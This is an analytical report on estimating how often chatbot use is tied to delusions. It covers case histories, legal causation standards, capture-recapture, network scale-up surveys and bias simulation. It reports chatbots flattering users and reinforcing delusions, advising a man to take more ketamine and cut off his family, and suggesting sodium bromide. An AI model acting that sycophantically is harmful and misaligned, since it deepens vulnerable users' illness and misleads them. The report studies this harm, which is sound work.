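Researchers could recruit people at high risk instead. If 5% of participants would normally become psychotic within a year, fewer than 500 people per arm would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But giving vulnerable people a chatbot suspected of worsening psychosis would be unethical. Comparing a company's standard chatbot with a version designed to be safer would be easier to justify.

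Companies already run trials of the necessary size. In an A/B test, a provider gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. Two groups of 89,000 would together be about 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI's A/B test of the April update measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The company later acknowledged that it lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. Counting the users in each group who showed signs of delusion would have been more useful. That count would still measure only what people write, and finding out who became ill would require users' consent to consult their medical records.

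### What recovery and relapse can show

With a suspected drug reaction, doctors look at whether the patient improves after stopping the drug and gets worse again after restarting it. If this happens more than once and nothing else changes, the drug is the likely cause. The 26-year-old woman described by Pierre and colleagues, who believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself, seems at first to fit this pattern. She recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and relapsed three months later. But several other things changed each time:

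| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intensive use | Interrupted | Resumed |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Prescribed stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Restarted |
| Sleep | 36 hours of lost sleep, then another sleepless night | Sleep medication available | Little sleep while travelling |

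Any of these changes, or a combination, could explain the recovery and the relapse. The 36 hours of lost sleep also came before she first used the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues point out that ChatGPT did little to encourage the second set of delusions. By then her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The second episode is therefore evidence that she could become psychotic without much encouragement from a chatbot. In the first episode, however, the logs show ChatGPT supplying ideas and reassurance as the delusion took shape.

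The 19-year-old who used a chatbot called Noah improved over about three months, but his doctors had made two changes at the same time. They helped him cut down his chatbot use, and they switched him from pills to injected medication, which he could not skip day by day. If the chatbot harmed him mainly by persuading him not to take his pills, the injections may have removed that harm even without a change in his chatbot use. Doctors cannot ethically restart the chatbot and stop the injections to test this.

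Single cases are most convincing when the harm is specific and has almost no background rate. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Very few people take bromide today, and its toxic effects are well known, so the link between the advice and the illness is fairly clear. For the same reason, an action can be easier to attribute to a chatbot than an illness is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he lived in a false universe. He increased his ketamine intake and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. A transcript containing that advice is good evidence about why he made those decisions, but weaker evidence about why he became delusional, since he was already taking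 ketamine.

### The argument over delusions

The strongest argument that an AI helped cause a harm combines a plausible mechanism with the order of events in chat logs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree, and finds that even this user can spiral into false beliefs. A simpler calculation shows how agreement can mislead. A woman who gives her theory a 1% chance of being true might assume that a well-informed adviser is four times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. On that assumption, five independent agreements should raise her estimate to about 91%. But if the adviser agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and her estimate should stay at 1%.

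The donated transcripts are consistent with this. Mehta and colleagues estimated that, at its average level, the chatbot's accumulated influence raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 46%. They also note that many healthy people have delusion-like ideas, but people who are ill hold them with more conviction and are more preoccupied and distressed by them. A chatbot that will always discuss the idea could turn an odd belief into a disabling one. Psychiatrists already accept that a breakup or a strong drug can trigger psychosis in a vulnerable person, so a chatbot would not have to be the only cause.

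The most serious doubt is that the same people might have become delusional anyway, about something else. Patients have long believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages. If a man who would once have believed this about his television now believes it about ChatGPT, then ChatGPT has changed the content of his illness but hasn't caused an additional case. Mehta and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they measured what people wrote rather than how ill they were.

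*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) adds that so many people use chatbots that there may already be reason to doubt that AI is a primary cause of psychosis. It compares "AI-induced psychosis" to a diagnosis of "job loss psychosis", which would reduce a complicated illness to a single event. Wide use does give some reason to doubt a large effect. If chatbots doubled the risk for all 800 million users, more than 200,000 extra people a year would need treatment, and psychiatric services might well notice. But wide use gives almost no reason to doubt a 5% increase in risk, or a large increase confined to a small group. The Ontario data end in 2023, which is too early to settle the question.

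*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) states that a causal relationship has yet to be established, which is accurate for the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. There is stronger evidence that chatbots have prolonged or worsened delusions in some people who were already vulnerable or unwell, but none of it shows how many people this has happened to.

### How courts divide the question

US courts separate general causation from specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), part of the federal judiciary's guide to scientific evidence, defines general causation as whether something can cause a disease and specific causation as whether it did so in a particular person. Epidemiology addresses general causation. The current edition of the judiciary's guide, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), likewise describes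 epidemiology as the study of whether exposure changes how often a disease occurs in a population.

To win damages, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Lawyers in cases about toxic substances often translate this into a relative risk above two, as Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) explains. If exposed people have a relative risk of RR, the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure is

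(RR − 1) ÷ RR

At a relative risk of 2, 50% of cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure. At 1.05, the share is 4.8%. A chatbot that raised the rate of psychosis by 5% could therefore cause more than 10,000 cases a year, yet no individual user could prove from statistics alone that the chatbot caused their psychosis.

A transcript could change that by showing that the patient belonged to a group at higher risk. If all 10,600 extra cases were among 20,000 patients whose chatbots had reinforced their delusions for weeks, the probability for a member of that group would be 53%, enough to meet the standard. Nobody yet has the data to identify such a group. The formula can also understate a chatbot's role. If a chatbot brings on an illness two years before it would otherwise have started, the patient has lost two healthy years, but a study that counts cases over a decade will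 show no increase.

Regulators can act on weaker evidence of causation than a court would require. Tortini quotes Judge Jack Weinstein as saying that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability of a causal link is very low. A regulator could therefore require safer AI replies to delusional users even if the evidence were too weak for any of those users to win a lawsuit.

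## Combining incomplete sources into a range

Even a regulator willing to act on weak evidence about cause needs a rough estimate of the number of cases. Analysts can produce one from incomplete sources by measuring the overlap between two lists of cases, scaling up a count to allow for missed cases, or asking people about their acquaintances. They can then test how much the unknowns could change the estimate. For AI-associated delusions that need psychiatric care, the Danish hospital records lead to a central estimate of about 64 new cases a year in a region of 1.4 million people, with a plausible range of 13 to 310.

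### The overlap between two lists

Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch carries a mark. Epidemiologists use the same method, capture-recapture, with two lists of people instead of two catches. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose a support group knows of 300 people with AI-associated delusions, hospitals know of 185, and 37 people are on both lists. The support group has found 37 of the 185 hospital cases, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all cases, the total would be 1,500. The two lists include 448 different people, so about 1,050 would be on neither. The 95% interval for the total, accounting only for chance, is roughly 1,100 to 1,900.

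*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions that must hold for the interval to be valid: the population stays the same between the two counts, nobody loses or misreads a mark, being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and everyone has the same chance of being found.

Famous cases violate the last two assumptions. Someone whose breakdown made the national news is likely to be on every list, while someone who recovered quietly at home may be on none. Suppose 17 of the 37 shared cases are famous ones that any list would include. Without them, the lists contain 283 and 168 people and share 20, which gives an estimate of about 2,380. Adding the 17 back brings the total to about 2,400, so the original estimate of 1,500 was much too low. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*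 notes that unequal chances of being found are enough to cause this problem, even if neither list feeds the other.

One list often feeds the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that in French studies of these diseases, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers. Similarly, a psychiatrist who writes "ChatGPT" in a patient's notes may also tell the family about a support group, so the same case can end up in both the medical records and the group's list.

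The estimate can also be too high if people on one list are less likely to appear on the other. A support group of mostly survivors would share few names with a court's list of deaths. If lists of 300 and 185 people shared only five names, the formula would give a total of 11,100.

Two lists are not enough to tell which of these errors is present, but a third can help. Suppose a third list is a fair sample of 200 cases, of which 20 are also on the first list and 12 on the second. The first list would then contain about 10% of all cases and the second about 6%, and both shares imply a total of about 3,000 instead of 1,500. With 3,000 cases, independent lists of 300 and 185 would share only 18 or 19 cases, so the 37 they do share suggest that both lists over-represent the same cases. If the third list over-represents those cases too, the new total will still be too low. The French review strongly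 recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that had used three.

Another option is to estimate a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used an estimator designed to give a lower bound on whooping cough cases, because doctors are less likely to test for and report mild ones. Mild cases of slow-building delusions are also less likely to be identified and reported.

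The existing AI databases are too small for these estimates. For 2025, the AI Incident Database contains six individual US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and the OECD's monitor contains three. The formula gives a total of six if all three OECD cases are among the six, nine if two are, 18 if one is, and no answer if none are. Both databases also depend on media coverage, so a death that no journalist wrote about has almost no chance of being on either list, and the formula could at best estimate the number of newsworthy cases.

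The entries are also hard to match, because the OECD's monitor can split one event into several entries. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database sometimes puts several closely related events under one title. Even a correct count of missing incidents would not give the number of people harmed, because incidents vary so much in size. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) deals with a similar problem by separately estimating the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them.

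### Why nobody can match the lists

Matching requires names, dates of birth or equally specific details, which privacy rules remove. The Danish researchers could not describe their 38 patients individually, because readers might have recognised them. Researchers also received the Human Line Project's chat logs without identifiers. Each missed match raises the estimate. If analysts recognised only half of the 37 shared cases in the example, their estimate would be about 3,000 instead of 1,500.

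One person seems to appear in two sources. Becker's Behavioral Health, summarising interviews by The New York Times, mentions a healthcare professional who is probably the UCSF patient with delusions about her dead brother. Readers can match the two accounts only because her story is so unusual. If a man with a more ordinary delusion of persecution appeared in both sources, they would count him twice.

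A trusted body could turn each person's name and date of birth into a scrambled code and compare the codes, so that neither the hospital nor the support group would see the other's list. Misspelled names would still cause some missed matches, and the support group would need its members' consent.

### Multiplying a count

A multiplier needs only one list and an estimate of the share of cases it contains. In the Danish records, notes on 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%) mentioned a chatbot, and notes on 38 of those patients described potentially harmful use. If clinicians record harmful use no more often than other use, then

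estimated cases = 38 × (patients who use chatbots ÷ 126)

If 20% of the patients used chatbots, there were about 10,800 users, 86 times as many as the notes show. Multiplying the 38 cases by 86 gives an estimate of about 3,300. If 40% used chatbots, the estimate is about 6,500.

Surveys of patients broadly support a figure between 20% and 40%, at least for recent years. Diel and colleagues found that 30.1% of patients at the psychotherapy clinic in Essen had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share was 46% among patients under 30, which matters because half of the Danish patients were 27 or younger. Bernaerts and colleagues cite surveys of people with a past or present mental health condition in which 38% of 771 Dutch adults and 49% of 499 US adults had used AI in this way. McBain and colleagues found a share of 27.7% among young Americans who had recently talked to a physician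 about their mental health.

Most of the Danish period came earlier, though. It began in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and a survey from early 2024 that Bernaerts and colleagues also cite found that only 5% of US students had sought mental health support from a chatbot. At 5%, the estimate falls to about 810 cases. The surveys also make the estimate too low in one respect, because they asked only about mental health use, while the Danish notes also mention patients who used chatbots for practical tasks.

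The assumption about recording is much harder to defend. It implies that 30% of all patients who used chatbots came to some harm, because 38 is 30% of 126. In the records from Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients with harmful use and 17 with neutral use, so the same assumption would mean that chatbots worsened psychosis in 62% of the psychotic patients who used them. Both figures are implausibly high, probably because clinicians record harmful use more often than harmless use.

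The next table shows how the Danish estimate changes if clinicians favour harmful use when they write their notes.

| How many times as likely clinicians are to record harmful use | Estimated cases if 20% of patients used chatbots | Estimated cases if 40% did |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 3,300 | 6,500 |
| 5 times | 860 | 1,700 |
| 20 times | 230 | 460 |
| 100 times | 46 | 93 |

Nobody has measured this ratio. If the notes describe real harm, the true number is between 38 and about 6,500.

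Disclosure rates give another multiplier. McBain and colleagues found that, of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. If 16.4% of the harmed Danish patients told their clinician, and every clinician wrote it down, 38 cases would represent about 230. The share who tell a physician must be lower than 16.4%, which would raise the estimate. But clinicians also hear about chatbot use from worried relatives, and a psychotic patient may talk mostly about the chatbot, both of which would lower the estimate.

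### Asking people about people they know

Surveys measure rare conditions poorly, because a sample of 2,000 people may not contain any cases. The network scale-up method also asks respondents about people they know. If each respondent reports on 300 acquaintances, the same survey covers 600,000 people, though many will be counted more than once. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* credits the method to Bernard, Killworth, Johnsen and Robinson, and researchers first used it to estimate the death toll of the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

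The method assumes that the people a respondent knows resemble the population as a whole. If m is the average number of cases that respondents know, c the average number of people they know, and t the total population, the number of cases e is

e = (m ÷ c) × t

People are bad at guessing how many others they know, so researchers ask about groups of known size. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of ten million are named Maria, and the average respondent knows three. Marias are 1% of the population, so the average respondent knows about 300 people. If 2,000 respondents between them know 60 people who developed delusions while using a chatbot, that is 0.03 per respondent. The estimate for the country is then 0.03 ÷ 300 × 10,000,000, or 1,000 cases.

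Network size alone can change the estimate considerably. In Japan, an internet survey in *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men* found an average network of 363.5 people, while earlier studies had found about 206 in cities and 197 in rural areas. Replacing 363.5 with 206 would raise any estimate by 76%.

A more serious problem, which researchers call a transmission effect, is that people do not know everything about their acquaintances. If only 40% of a patient's acquaintances know about the delusion, the 1,000 cases in the example should be 2,500. *Population size estimation of female sex workers using network scale-up method* describes a "visibility factor" that corrects for this, but researchers have to measure it, for instance by asking patients how many of their acquaintances know. Barrier effects arise when some respondents are unlikely to know anyone in the group,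 so a survey of pensioners would find few delusions among students.

### Scott Alexander's readers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a simple version of the method in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He invited readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

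Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 such contacts, for a total of 623,400 people, which gives one case per 8,100 people. He rounded this to one in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

He also asked how many of these contacts had an identical twin or were named Michael, and compared the answers with known rates. The two figures were 0.3% and 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% and 1.3% for Michaels. This close match is good evidence that assuming 150 contacts was reasonable. It doesn't show whether respondents would notice a contact's delusion, because people already know their friends' names.

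Respondents could also have seen cases that were not there. About 70 people reported a case, so if 1% of the 4,156 had mistaken a friend's enthusiasm for psychosis, they would account for about 42 of those 70. The descriptions suggest that mistakes of this kind did happen. Alexander could classify 66 of them:

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
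| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor; developed odd ideas but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |
| Did not seem psychotic, such as a romance with an AI | 6 |

He based a stricter estimate, one in 100,000 people a year, on the six people who became fully psychotic without a known risk factor. Six is a small number, and friends may not know about an earlier breakdown or a relative with schizophrenia.

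Alexander acknowledges that his readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than the general public, but he thinks these differences roughly cancel out. He also considers whether two readers might report the same friend. This would make the result less precise but would not bias the rate, because the friend would be counted twice among the contacts as well as twice among the cases.

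Alexander's yearly rate is more doubtful. By 2025 ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and if the 77 cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be about one in 16,000. His rate also covers all contacts, including any who didn't use chatbots. If only half used them, the rate among users would be twice as high. He presents his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is reasonable evidence at that level of precision.

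### Asking clinicians

Clinicians can recognise psychosis better than a friend can, but they see only people who seek care. In January 2026 The New York Times reported accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about patients and chatbots. Becker's describes their experiences as overwhelmingly negative, although some mentioned benefits, such as practising skills. Clinicians with an alarming case had more reason to talk to a reporter than those with nothing to report. Calculating a rate from their answers would require knowing how many clinicians the newspaper approached and how many patients each one treated.

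A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento gave a denominator with her count. She said that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges in a year. That is 7%, with an interval from about 1% to 22%, and it applies only to people accused of violent crimes. The Vanderbilt psychologist with seven such patients works at the hospital whose records Bergson and colleagues searched, so adding those seven to the 28 in the records could count some people twice.

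The American Psychological Association surveyed a random sample of psychologists. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 1,242 licensed psychologists completed the survey in April 2026. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, while 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But the completion rate was only 6.3%, and psychologists who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond.

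The 15% is also a share of psychologists, not patients. If every psychologist had 60 patients, and those 15% each had one such patient, the share of patients would be 0.25%. A psychologist with seven cases counts the same as a psychologist with one. "Distorted thinking" also covers much more than delusions.

In a smaller survey, the case definition changes between the question and the summary. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) reports that members were asked whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. The summary describes these 31 as having encountered someone who used AI "for mental-health purposes", which could include a patient who only asked ChatGPT for breathing exercises.

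These surveys would be more useful if clinicians reported how many patients they had treated in the past month and how many of those patients had new or worsening delusions alongside chatbot use.

### Bounds that assume nothing about missing cases

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to show how much the data establish without any assumption about the people who are missing. The analyst calculates the result twice, once as if none of the missing people were cases and once as if all of them were:

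lowest share = share of cases among those observed × share observed

highest share = lowest share + share missing

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of answers that are missing. At the Essen clinic, 245 of 1,048 patients said they had consulted a chatbot and 236 did not answer the question. If those who answered told the truth, the share who had consulted one is between 23% and 46%. For the psychologists, assuming for simplicity that the 15% applied to everyone who completed the survey, the true share could be from 0.9% to 94.6%, because 93.7% of the sample is missing.

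For the Danish records, the bounds without any assumptions are 38 and 53,974, because any patient whose notes don't mention a chatbot could still have been harmed by one. Each assumption then lowers the top of the range:

| Assumption added | Range of harmed patients |
|---|---|
| None, except that the 38 recorded cases are genuine | 38 to 53,974 |
| At most 40% of patients used a chatbot | 38 to 21,600 |
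| Clinicians record harmful use at least as often as other use | 38 to 6,500 |

Readers can see how each assumption affects the range and reject any they find implausible. But the range presents 6,500 as no less credible than 300, although 6,500 would mean chatbots had harmed 30% of the patients who used them.

### Simulating the unknowns

Bias analysis uses judgements about which values of each unknown are more likely. The analyst writes the estimate as a formula, gives each unknown a range, draws a random value from each range and calculates the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval that reflects uncertainty about bias as well as chance.

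Of the 38 Danish patients, 11 had delusions that had worsened. ChatGPT was available for about two and a half years of the study period, so the average was 4.4 recorded cases a year. To estimate all new cases that needed care, an analyst has to allow for people who never reached the psychiatric service and for patients whose cases the search did not find:

new cases a year = (recorded cases × share that are genuine) ÷ (2.5 × share of cases in care that the study counted × share of people needing care who reached it)

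These cases include delusions that the chatbot did not cause. The 30% to 80% range for reaching care is the one assumed earlier for the Danish and Vanderbilt searches. Multiplying the other four steps in that table gives about 3% to 40% for the share of cases counted. The analysis below draws values so that each doubling is equally likely, so 5–10% is as likely as 10–20%.

| Unknown | Assumed range | Share of the variation in the results | Top of the interval ÷ bottom, if this were known exactly |
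|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in care that the study counted | 3–40% | 74% | 5.5 |
| Chance variation in the 11 recorded cases | 5.5–19.7 | 12% | 18 |
| Share of people needing care who reached it | 30–80% | 11% | 19 |
| Share of recorded cases that are genuine | 60–100% | 3% | 23 |

The central estimate is about 64 new cases a year in the region, or 4.5 per 100,000 residents. The 95% interval runs from 13 to 310 cases, or 0.9 to 22 per 100,000, so the upper bound is about 24 times the lower bound. These figures describe an average year in the period up to June 2025, when fewer people used chatbots than now.

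Alexander's survey gives a rough comparison. Of his 66 classified cases, the 25 people who were already psychotic or had become fully psychotic probably needed care, and the 19 with risk factors may have needed it. Scaled up to all 77 reports, this gives 4.7 cases per 100,000 contacts if only the first group is counted and 8.2 if both are. Both figures fall inside the Danish interval, but that interval is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

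The simulation's results depend on what the analyst assumes about the unknown percentages. If the analyst drew each percentage evenly instead, so that 30–40% was as likely as 10–20%, the middle result would fall from 64 to about 35 with no change in the data. The unknowns may also be linked. A region with overstretched clinics might both turn more patients away and keep poorer notes. If the two shares always rose and fell together, the interval would widen to about 10 to 420. *Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies*, which estimates the number of people who inject drugs in part of Estonia, warns that such estimates are sensitive to prior beliefs and suggests that bounds may be more credible, although less precise.

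Applying the last row of the bounds table to the 11 patients with delusions gives about 4 to 750 cases a year among people already in care. The simulation also covers people who needed care but didn't get it. Its interval is still narrower, but only because it assigns extreme combinations a low probability.

Measuring the share of cases in care that ordinary notes miss would narrow the estimate most. Trained interviewers at a hospital could ask every patient with new or worsening delusions about chatbot use, and speak to a relative where possible. They would then check the notes written by the patient's own clinician, who would not know the interviewer's findings. If the interviewers found 50 cases and the usual search found 10 of them, the share counted would be 20%, with an interval from about 11% to 33%. That result would cut the ratio between the top and bottom of the estimate from 24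 to about 8. At the middle estimate, roughly 30 cases a year reach the Danish service, so one region could finish the study in less than two years.
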